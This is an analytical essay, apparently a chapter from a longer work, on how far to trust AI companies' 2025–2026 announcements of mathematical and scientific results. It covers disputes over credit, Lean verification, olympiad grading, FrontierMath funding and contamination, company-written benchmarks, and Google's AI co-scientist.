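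Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports Buckmaster's account of what came next. He wrote that rumours of the pair's progress reached OpenAI, which then concentrated on forcing and finished the full problem over a weekend. He said that on a call that Sunday, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, offered him sole authorship of a Navier–Stokes paper that would credit the company's model. Bubeck allegedly wanted to exclude Alpöge, a competitor's employee. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to go public, someone on the call replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

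At the press briefing, Bubeck denied that the pair's work had influenced OpenAI's. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," he said in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. He added that the model had solved the Euler problem independently, by completely different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI wrote that its effort began on 1 September after it heard a rumour, which it later connected with Buckmaster and Alpöge. By its account, it finished the Lean verification on 6 September and then contacted them, believing they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It says it offered them access to all its prompts and a joint announcement recognising their priority.

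Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour, but they disagree about what the company learned from it. If OpenAI heard only that someone had solved Navier–Stokes, it would have learned that the problem was solvable, which is useful in deciding where to use computing power but does not supply a method. If the rumour included the word "forcing", OpenAI would have been able to rule out most of the possible approaches at once.

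Buckmaster found the method suspicious because, as far as he knew, almost nobody else was pursuing it. But the official statement of the prize problem lists blowup under a smooth force among the acceptable solutions, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had been studying forced blowup for several years. A capable model could have combined these ideas without a leak. The timing makes Buckmaster's suspicion reasonable but does not prove what OpenAI knew. A dated record of every prompt, including abandoned ones, would be much better evidence.

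A second question is whether OpenAI used the pair's data. The two had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, thinking it was private. Buckmaster said Bubeck told him the model had no access to those sessions, but did not answer when he asked about training. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI later stated that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Outsiders cannot check this. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether the company had used his data and was not accusing anyone, but some later coverage reported his question as an allegation that it had.

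The claim that the model worked alone depends on what counts as help. According to Buckmaster, Bubeck had told Alpöge that people contributed very little, and Buckmaster at first heard that OpenAI had simply given the model the problem statement. During the call, he learned that a team had tried several approaches and started the model on easier problems. OpenAI reports that the work involved 2.7 million messages between AI agents and about 130 billion tokens of output, roughly as much text as a million books. A mathematician with a subscription could not repeat that effort, even with access to the same model.

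People also disagree about whether OpenAI solved the right problem, because its proof uses a force term. Most experts leave this term out of the equations because they had assumed it made no difference to blowup. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls it "a controversial loophole" that nevertheless seems to make the proof eligible for the million-dollar prize. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize, and recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the forced Euler equations. According to Tao, by 20 November there was also a readable but incomplete AI-assisted proof of blowup without a force.

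### Seven hundred papers at once

OpenAI announced results on a larger scale than before on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems through its website and a public code repository. An unreleased model had produced most of the papers. The company said it used advice from a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study to decide how to release them.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee also asked one of OpenAI's released models about a high-profile result, and the response called it a serious hallucination. This is poor evidence about whether the result is correct, because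 the released model may have been too weak to assess the proof. But it suggests that customers could not rely on that model to check the stronger model's work.

OpenAI soon retracted or amended several papers. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long worked on formal proof, counted three retractions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. All three were due to a sign error, and none of the papers came with Lean code. Three retractions out of 722 papers is about 0.4%, but careful readers had not been through every paper, so the true number of errors could be higher.

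Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those cases, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from section 5. It seemed to Buzzard that OpenAI had published before some of the formal versions were finished. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw a Lean file with a paper could easily have assumed that the file verified the main theorem.

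### What a Lean proof settles

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the paper's? Does the code compile, meaning Lean processes it without errors? Does it prove that formal statement and not an altered one? And does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks each step? He says Lean has had one such bug. He had no reason to expect OpenAI's October proofs to fail these tests, but as of 12 November nobody had systematically checked them.

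He illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation allows a = b = c = 0, which makes the statement false. Lean accepts the false statement as properly written, although it would reject any attempt to prove it.

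An expert can spot that mistake at a glance, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom Math, the company that Ken Ono joined, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to understand the statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

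Even a correct formal proof may not confirm the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean had verified the theorem but not the proof they submitted.

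The same thing happened on a larger scale with Navier–Stokes. At one point OpenAI's written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. In another place the written and formal proofs establish different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code verifies the theorem but the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse an intermediate step from the paper. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists forced Navier–Stokes blowup among formalised theorems, and the mismatch does not contradict that.

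| Belief about an announcement | What a Lean proof settles | What other evidence a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| The result is correct | Almost everything, if the four tests succeed | An expert's comparison of the formal statement with the advertised one |
| The result is new | Nothing | A literature search by specialists |
| The model did it alone | Nothing | Prompts, logs and a record of what staff did |
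| A customer's model will do the same | Nothing | Access to the model, its running cost and the number of failures |

### Announcements from Google and Anthropic

Some results need no Lean proof. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5 was working on the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July 2026. Alpöge, who had given it the problem, announced that it had found a counterexample.

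The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) has an inverse, because subtracting y² recovers x. A rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the rule has an inverse of the same kind.

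One counterexample is enough to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Readers can calculate its determinant themselves and check, for instance, that two different inputs give the same output. Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this one was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Mathematicians therefore didn't need to trust Anthropic, Alpöge or a proof checker to know that the counterexample worked. But they couldn't learn from checking it how many conjectures Claude had tried before, or how much Alpöge had guided Claude.

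Anthropic began its next announcement, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026), by writing that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and that "it didn't succeed". The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, all lie on a single line. Claude had instead raised a known minimum for the fraction of these zeros that lie on the line. Scientific American still found it necessary to explain, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Anthropic's text was accurate, but its opening associated a minor advance with the most famous problem in mathematics.

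In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the achievement was the translation into Lean. Buzzard was well placed to judge it because he had been working on his own formal proof by a more modern route. He congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026), under the title "Anthropic has beaten me to it". But he had refused to vouch for the 13 million lines of code until he could see them compile. His computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard was independent of the company and somewhat disappointed, but he needed its help to check the proof.

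Google has provided the best example of a company reporting how many problems its system attempted, not just its successes. A research paper in November 2025 described AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving solutions to mathematical problems. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried it on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It slightly improved the best known solution on 23, matched it on 36, and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have achieved any one of the improvements in a few months.

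From these figures, a reader can estimate that the system will improve on existing work about a third of the time, at least on problems like the ones the team chose. As with testimonials, a list of only the 23 successes would have been consistent with almost any success rate.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later built a system that proposes proofs and checks them in Lean. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes their May 2026 report that the system had solved nine open Erdős problems. Lean guards against faulty reasoning, but it could not have prevented OpenAI's mistake of October 2025, because all ten of Weil's solutions were already known and a formal proof does not show that a solution is new.

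Neither company has always been so forthcoming. Google waited more than a year to publish the methods behind AlphaProof, and both have announced results from models that outsiders could not use. The comparison is between individual announcements, and there are too few of them to rank the companies' honesty reliably.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Three months after Anthropic reported Claude's failure, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note and a 17-million-line Lean library on his website. He had not published a paper, because the written version he and Claude drafted ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge openly admitted he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

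Volunteers checked the proof in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, addresses Buzzard's four questions in turn. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement they had to prove. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.

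Several checkers, some independent of Lean's developers and written in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. Formal proofs show, relative to standard set theory, that two of these checkers cannot accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that Alpöge's proof is correct. These checks were much stronger than any outsiders had made of OpenAI's October papers, and they did not require trusting Anthropic.

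A second proof, posted the same day, shows how unusual this was. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months going through it. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to look for problems in the argument and had written to Vakil with their findings. Mathematicians could rely on Alpöge's proof long before anyone could explain it from beginning to end, but they could not yet rely on Masullo's, even though they could read it.

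Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea and wrote, in a passage Slashdot quotes, that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". But he is a number theorist, and he had guided Claude repeatedly. Torres cites Quanta, which contrasts this expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann hypothesis is a much greater achievement, but the single-prompt results may be better evidence of what a model can do without an expert's guidance. A biologist or engineer who lacks Alpöge's training should not expect to get results like his from Claude.

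The announcement came one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge called the cynical interpretation of the timing false and said he had discussed a constraint on the timing with the company's leaders. Whatever the reason for the date, Anthropic had just sold shares and had an obvious interest in the publicity, but the timing did not affect the results of the checks on the proof.

### How the announcements held up

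Claims that the results were correct held up best. Outside mathematicians or proof checkers confirmed the most famous results, and the known retractions are a tiny share of the October papers. Most of the corrections and complaints concerned novelty and credit, which are harder for a company to check automatically and easier to exaggerate in a short post. When the next announcement comes, it makes sense for readers to accept a properly checked theorem quickly but wait a few days for specialists to say what was already in the literature.

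The claim about customers is harder to judge, because most of the models were internal at the time. Some were released soon afterwards. OpenAI announced its ten Astra results in early August, and by early October Bastounis and colleagues were using a version of Astra in ChatGPT. An internal demonstration can therefore be a useful early sign of what customers will get, but it doesn't show how often the released version succeeds or how much computing power the company used.

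Sceptics have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he too underestimated progress on FrontierMath, the collection of hard maths problems that OpenAI paid for. He predicted that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

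His finding is about the general pace of AI, so it cannot show that any particular announcement was fair. But it does count against judging AI's progress by an embarrassing announcement, as the Erdős posts might have encouraged people to do. Someone who concluded from those posts in October 2025 that AI was years away from solving famous problems would have been wrong by the following May.

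## Benchmarks and contests in which the company has a hand

When a company announces that its model has solved a research problem, it has usually chosen the problem, and it can leave out the ones the model failed to solve. Contests and benchmarks seem to remove that choice. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so failures lower the score.

A company can influence the result of a benchmark or contest at several points. Whoever writes the problems decides which abilities the test measures. Anyone who sees the problems beforehand can train a model on them or similar ones. Whoever runs the model decides how much computing power it uses and how many attempts it gets. Graders decide whether an argument with a small gap earns full marks. Whoever controls publication can announce a good score immediately and never mention a bad one. Outside control of one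 stage does not stop the company from influencing the others. For instance, an honest grader has no way of knowing that a company ran its model a hundred times and submitted the best answer.

### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school pupils six problems, worth seven marks each, over two days, with four and a half hours each day. The problems are new every year, so contamination is unlikely if a company tests its model promptly and without internet access. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported 35 marks out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth.

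According to OpenAI's announcement, which the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces, three former medallists marked each of its proofs independently and then agreed on a score. Google instead sent its answers to the olympiad's own graders. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google's 35 marks.

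The choice of graders mattered because losing a single mark would have turned gold into silver. vEnhance, a coordinator, describes the normal procedure in the blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). Coordinators write a detailed marking scheme before the exam, read the pupils' scripts, and then discuss each score with the leader of the pupil's team. The 2025 scheme for problem 3 was so strict that vEnhance several times had to call over a senior colleague to confirm it to a leader. These schemes are confidential, so OpenAI's graders presumably worked without them.

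OpenAI reduced this doubt by publishing its model's proofs. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* read through three of them and expected each to get full marks, although one repeated itself at length without making progress.

Google's phrase "officially graded and certified" also drew objections. *IMO 2025* (2025), by a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems, says that employees of an unnamed AI company took laptops to graders at a dinner after the closing ceremony and asked them to mark solutions on the spot. The volunteer calls any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best", because consulting a few graders is not the same as going through the full process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that no formal agreement governed the companies' participation. A pupil's mark on a problem is published even if it is zero, but companies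 had no obligation to publish theirs.

Dolinar's statement is good evidence that Google's five answers were correct, but it doesn't show whether graders treated them exactly as they treated the pupils' scripts. Google also acknowledges, in a note at the foot of its announcement, that the IMO's review did not cover the company's "system, processes, or underlying model".

### Who announced first

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, within an hour of the pupils receiving their medals, and Google followed on Monday. Willison (2025) collects the two companies' explanations of the timing. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said his company had respected the IMO board's original request to wait until experts had verified the results and the pupils had received the acclaim they deserved. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that an IMO board member had asked his company to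 wait until after the ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI wasn't taking part officially, and the board may have given the official participants a condition that its member did not pass on to OpenAI. Brown says that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to try a version of the contest in Lean, and that OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. A harsher version, in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, is that OpenAI ignored a request to wait a week and announced its result before the ceremony had ended. The person who posted that version got it second-hand through a friend, and the volunteer's account contradicts the claim about the ceremony.

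Regardless of what OpenAI had agreed to, the announcement drew attention away from the contestants. The volunteer thought the pupils deserved attention for much longer than an hour, and complained that the press had since concentrated on the models. Other companies then rushed to release their own results. A few days' delay can give a rival the headline, so a company has a strong reason to want control over the date.

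### Comparing models with pupils

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, disputes the gold-medal comparison, which suggests that the models and the pupils sat the same exam. She says models often generate several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. This is like letting several pupils work separately and hand in only the strongest answer.

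Allowing a model many attempts can raise its score substantially. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on 20% of its attempts and can always recognise a correct solution. With one attempt, it has a 20% chance of full marks. With 32 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8^32, or less than 0.1%. Real models sometimes pick the wrong solution, which makes the gain smaller. Google said its model explored many solutions in parallel, but neither company's announcement included the number of attempts or the amount of computing power.

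Terence Tao made the point by imagining a team leader who lets the six pupils work together, gives them hints, submits only their best answer, and quietly withdraws the team if no answer is good enough. In a post that The Sizzle quotes, he wrote that people should be wary of "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" unless someone other than the competing teams had chosen the test method. Dolinar said the IMO could not check how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results were repeatable.

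Google disclosed that it gave its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach olympiad questions. Pupils also spend years studying past solutions and learning such tips, but they can't take the solutions into the exam. OpenAI said its model worked without tools or internet access and used no methods designed specifically for the olympiad.

These objections weaken the claim that a model is as good as a gifted 17-year-old under equal conditions, but they matter less to someone who wants a problem solved. For that person, making 32 attempts is a good method if the model can identify which one worked, and the extra attempts only add to the bill.

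The models' gold-medal score was also less surprising than it sounded. The first five problems were unusually accessible that year, vEnhance writes, and 45 pupils tied on exactly 35 marks. Only six of about 630 contestants completely solved the sixth, Willison notes. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that Google's Deep Think had already solved a US olympiad problem with a higher difficulty rating in May, so the gold medal mostly confirmed an ability observers could have known about.

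In an interview with Scientific American, members of OpenAI's team presented the model's failure to answer the sixth problem as a step towards solving AI "hallucination", since the model had not invented a proof. This would be valuable to researchers, but one unanswered problem can't show how reliably a model will give no answer rather than make one up.

Customers could not use either company's gold-medal model at the time. OpenAI said it did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competition problems, found that the best model it tried earned slightly less than 40% of the marks on the same exam, compared with 83% for the two companies' unreleased models. A mathematician who subscribed to a chatbot because of the July headlines would have got a model that performed closer to the lower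 score.

Sceptics were right that an olympiad medal did not show that a model could do research, but within ten months an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

### The olympiad a year later

In July 2026 AI models earned perfect scores at the maths olympiad for the first time. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, earned all 42 marks. The model was the smallest in its family and still in testing. Huawei also announced a perfect score that week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

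The arrangements had improved. Companies received the problems only after the pupils had taken the exam, and had to submit answers within a time limit. RedNote said the rules prohibited human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. But the companies still ran their own models, and the reports relied on the companies for the scores.

Deedy Das of the investment firm Menlo Ventures offered a rough check. He said he had given the questions himself to four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored 42, which is full marks. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so Das isn't neutral, but he reported the same score for three of its competitors. If he was right, the olympiad can no longer help a researcher choose between the best models.

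Other contests have tried to set written rules for AI models. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence created a separate track for models in its 2026 contest, with a jury that checks how entrants produced their answers. Under the published rules (IOAI, 2026), an internal model can receive a ranking for reference but not an award. The organisers, not the companies, state any comparison with human contestants. They release each model's percentile but not its score, so a reader can learn that a model beat most of the others but not how many problems it solved.

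Organisers may also have a financial interest in AI companies' participation. IOAI's *AI Model Track* page offers sponsors two free entries and everyone else one. Each further model costs €25,000. Entrants may nominate a jury member, whom the organisers must approve. The July 2025 committee minutes of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, record that invitations to AI companies had come up during sponsorship talks without the committee's involvement (IOI, 2025). One member raised the backlash at the mathematical olympiad as a warning.

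### FrontierMath

Companies release models all year round, and many want a test that is harder than an olympiad. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, so a program can check a model's response. Automatic marking leaves little room for generous grading, but it also lets a model earn the point without a valid proof.

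Leading models scored below 2% when the benchmark appeared. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and Meyer reports that it had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding secret until the day it unveiled o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He acknowledged that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said it had agreed verbally not to train on them.

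The complaint had come from a contractor, who wrote that Epoch AI had not kept the mathematicians who contributed problems informed. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later the founder of Axiom Math, said six major contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. The contributors had grounds to object whether or not OpenAI misused the problems, because they thought they were helping to build a neutral benchmark while one of the companies it was supposed to measure owned their work.

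Access could have helped OpenAI even if it kept its word. A developer who can read the problems learns which topics they cover, and can write similar ones to train a model on or release whichever version of the model scores best. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the company, asked whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". No evidence has emerged that it did. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said at the time that he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

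Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. The gap did not show that OpenAI had invented its figure, because the released model was different, OpenAI had used far more computing power, and Epoch AI ran a larger set of problems. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch AI's result. But most people remembered 25%, and someone who bought access to o3 for hard mathematics should have expected performance nearer to 10%.

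Epoch AI responded to the controversy by disclosing what OpenAI owned and could see, and promised to be open with contributors about funding and access in future. It also reserved a *hold-out set* of about 50 problems whose solutions it would not give OpenAI. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has seen than on the hold-out set, contamination is a likely explanation.

Fifty problems are too few to detect anything but a large difference, however. A model that solves 25% of such problems on average will usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set of 50, just by chance. If it scored 30% on the problems that OpenAI could see and 22% on the others, nobody could tell whether access had helped. Even with the hold-out set, OpenAI can still decide when to announce its own score and how much computing power to use.

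In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of about 50 still harder problems, which OpenAI also funded. At launch, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

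Contamination is a poor explanation for Astra's score of 97.6%. Epoch AI had not given OpenAI the solutions to 20 of the original Tier 4 problems. The model missed only about one problem in 40, so if the revised version has a similar hold-out set, Astra must have solved nearly all of that too.

### The Berkeley meeting

Epoch AI brought about 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025 to collect problems for Tier 4. They worked in small groups and tried their ideas on o4-mini, which OpenAI had already released. Writers earned $7,500 for each problem the model could not solve. Participants signed a confidentiality agreement and discussed the problems on the messaging app Signal to keep them out of future models' training data.

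In June, Scientific American described the event as a secret meeting at which researchers struggled to outsmart AI. In its account, Ken Ono, who was helping to run the event, gave the model what he considered a good doctoral-level problem and watched it review the literature, try a simpler version, and produce a correct answer within about ten minutes. He said he found this frightening. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that the model could not solve.

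Ono's surprise was useful evidence, since he knew the subject and had watched the model work. But secrecy is normal when writing an exam, even though it made the meeting sound sinister. The mathematicians were also looking for problems with a short answer that a program could check, which excludes most of their work. A model may reach such an answer by spotting a pattern or guessing well, without the proof a mathematician would have to supply.

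Here too, the number of problems the groups tried is unknown, so nobody can calculate a success rate from ten failures and a few striking successes.

The selection method also lowered later scores. The groups discarded problems that o4-mini could solve and kept those it couldn't, so models of similar ability were bound to do badly on what remained. Largely because of how Epoch AI collected the problems, readers could easily conclude from reports of the June meeting that AI was overtaking mathematicians, or might conclude from the 5% score in July that it was nowhere near doing so.

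OpenAI had less influence over the Berkeley meeting than over its own o3 announcement. It was paying for the benchmark, but outside mathematicians wrote the problems and had a financial reason to write ones the model couldn't solve. Because o4-mini was publicly available, anyone could test it on similar problems.

### Benchmarks that companies write themselves

In December 2025 OpenAI published FrontierScience, its own benchmark in physics, chemistry and biology, whereas FrontierMath had involved an outside organisation. One part has 100 short-answer questions written by former olympiad medallists. The other has 60 research tasks written by scientists with doctorates, and each task has a ten-point marking scheme. GPT-5.2, the company's best model at the time, scored 77% on the first part and 25% on the second.

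OpenAI recruited the writers, chose the questions, ran the models, used another of its models, GPT-5, to mark the answers, and published the scores. Using a model saves money, because a scientist might need an hour to mark one research answer properly, but a model may make the same errors as the related models it marks. If both make the same mistake about a chemical reaction, the marking model can accept a wrong answer as correct.

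OpenAI discarded questions that its internal models could already answer, and acknowledged that this probably made the benchmark harder for its models than for competitors'. It also released the 160 questions so that outsiders could run and mark them themselves. The test will become less useful over time because the published questions can now end up in training data, but OpenAI kept others back to help detect this.

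Google's researchers have also written olympiad-style benchmarks, which they say played a crucial role in achieving the 2025 gold-medal score. On the harder proof-writing test, their model scored 65.7%, 42.4 percentage points ahead of the best model from any other company. Google had used these tests to develop its model, whereas its competitors had not. The lead may well reflect real ability, since the same model did well on the olympiad's new problems, but its size is a poor guide to how the models would compare on a test new to all of them.

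| Announced result | Who wrote the problems | Who ran the model | Who marked the answers | Who announced the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 olympiad | The olympiad | OpenAI | Former medallists working with OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google, 2025 olympiad | The olympiad | Google | Olympiad coordinators | Google, with the IMO's permission |
| o3 on FrontierMath, December 2024 | Mathematicians, with OpenAI's funding | OpenAI | OpenAI, against known answers | OpenAI |
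| o3 on FrontierMath, April 2025 | Mathematicians, with OpenAI's funding | Epoch AI | Epoch AI, against known answers | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 on FrontierScience | Scientists working with OpenAI | OpenAI | GPT-5 | OpenAI |

### The case for company money

Good tests are expensive. At $7,500 each, the ten problems from Berkeley would have cost $75,000 in prizes alone. Marking written proofs adds to the expense because it takes experts' time, and even First Proof, an independent test, needed paid graders. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the mathematician Lauren Williams calls the grading "a painful, thankless task". Universities seldom reward this work. Without OpenAI's money, FrontierMath, which other developers also came to use, might have been much smaller or might not have existed.

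Companies also publish poor scores. OpenAI's earlier models were among those that scored below 2% on FrontierMath, and the company reported 25% on its own research tasks when it could have reported only the 77%. This counts against the suspicion that it pays for tests merely to advertise high scores. But a low score on a new benchmark does a company little harm if its competitors do as badly, and it makes the next model look better. OpenAI could present o3's 25% on FrontierMath as a breakthrough because earlier models had all scored below 2% six weeks before.

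A company makes a bigger concession when it publishes a test that a competitor wins. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as writing legal briefs and engineering plans. Experts compared the models' work with that of human professionals, without knowing which was which, and rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 highest among the models.

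## Claims in biology, chemistry and medicine

A model's suggestion about how bacteria share genes, or about a better battery material, is harder to check than its answer to an olympiad problem, which already has a known solution. Someone must grow the cells or make the compound, and the result may still be ambiguous after months of work.

Novelty is harder to establish too. The relevant facts may be spread over dozens of papers, none of which states the finding outright, so even specialists can disagree about whether a result was already known. A correct and new result may also turn out to be useless, and it can take years to find that out. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues write in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025) that an AI-generated hypothesis "can take decades to validate".

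Companies release models every few months, so they cannot wait to see whether one leads to a new drug, a working battery or healthier patients. They instead announce results they can measure sooner, such as a match with an unpublished finding, a calculation that a crystal would be stable, a score on simulated patients, or a protein that sticks to its target in a test. All of these are evidence, but a reader has to work out how far each one is from those outcomes.

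### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google introduced the AI co-scientist, a system in which several copies of its Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known success involved José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team studied cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside a protein shell. The shell needs a tail to get the DNA into a new cell, and it takes one from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. A phage tail usually fits only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs are found in many species.

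The team found that the shells can leave a cell without tails and attach to tails outside it, including those from phages that infect other species. Before publishing this, the researchers put their original question to Google's system. They wanted to know how cf-PICIs spread across so many bacterial species, according to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that the system returned several suggestions two days later, including the team's own answer. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

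This was a better test than most testimonials describe. The answer was not public, so the system could not have found it online, and Penadés could recognize the right answer. But the system had a 2023 paper from his team to work from, which described how these elements take tails from phages. The paper lacked the idea that this could happen outside the cell. The researchers had assumed at the time that a cf-PICI could use only tails from a phage infecting the same cell.

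The system may have overcome that assumption through good reasoning or may have overlooked it, and a single answer is not enough to tell which. Either way, the answer was closer to the published work than a reader of the headline would think, though the remaining step was important.

The comparison of two days with ten years is also misleading, because the team spent much of its time on experiments, which the researchers noted they would still have needed if they had used the AI from the start. By the time they tried the AI, they had also learned which question was worth asking. Someone who did not know the answer would have had to choose among the system's suggestions. If there were five, each took a year to test, and the laboratory tried them in random order, it would need three years on average to find the right one. A reliable ranking would shorten the wait, but one example is weak evidence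 of how reliable the system's ranking is.

Gottweis and colleagues published their account of the test in the journal Cell in 2025. Publication let others examine the question and the method, but it did not add more cases. The drug experiments are more useful evidence that the system can predict results that nobody yet knows. Google's researchers gave experts the system's 30 highest-ranked proposals for reusing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The experts chose five for laboratory tests, and three of the drugs killed leukaemia cells.

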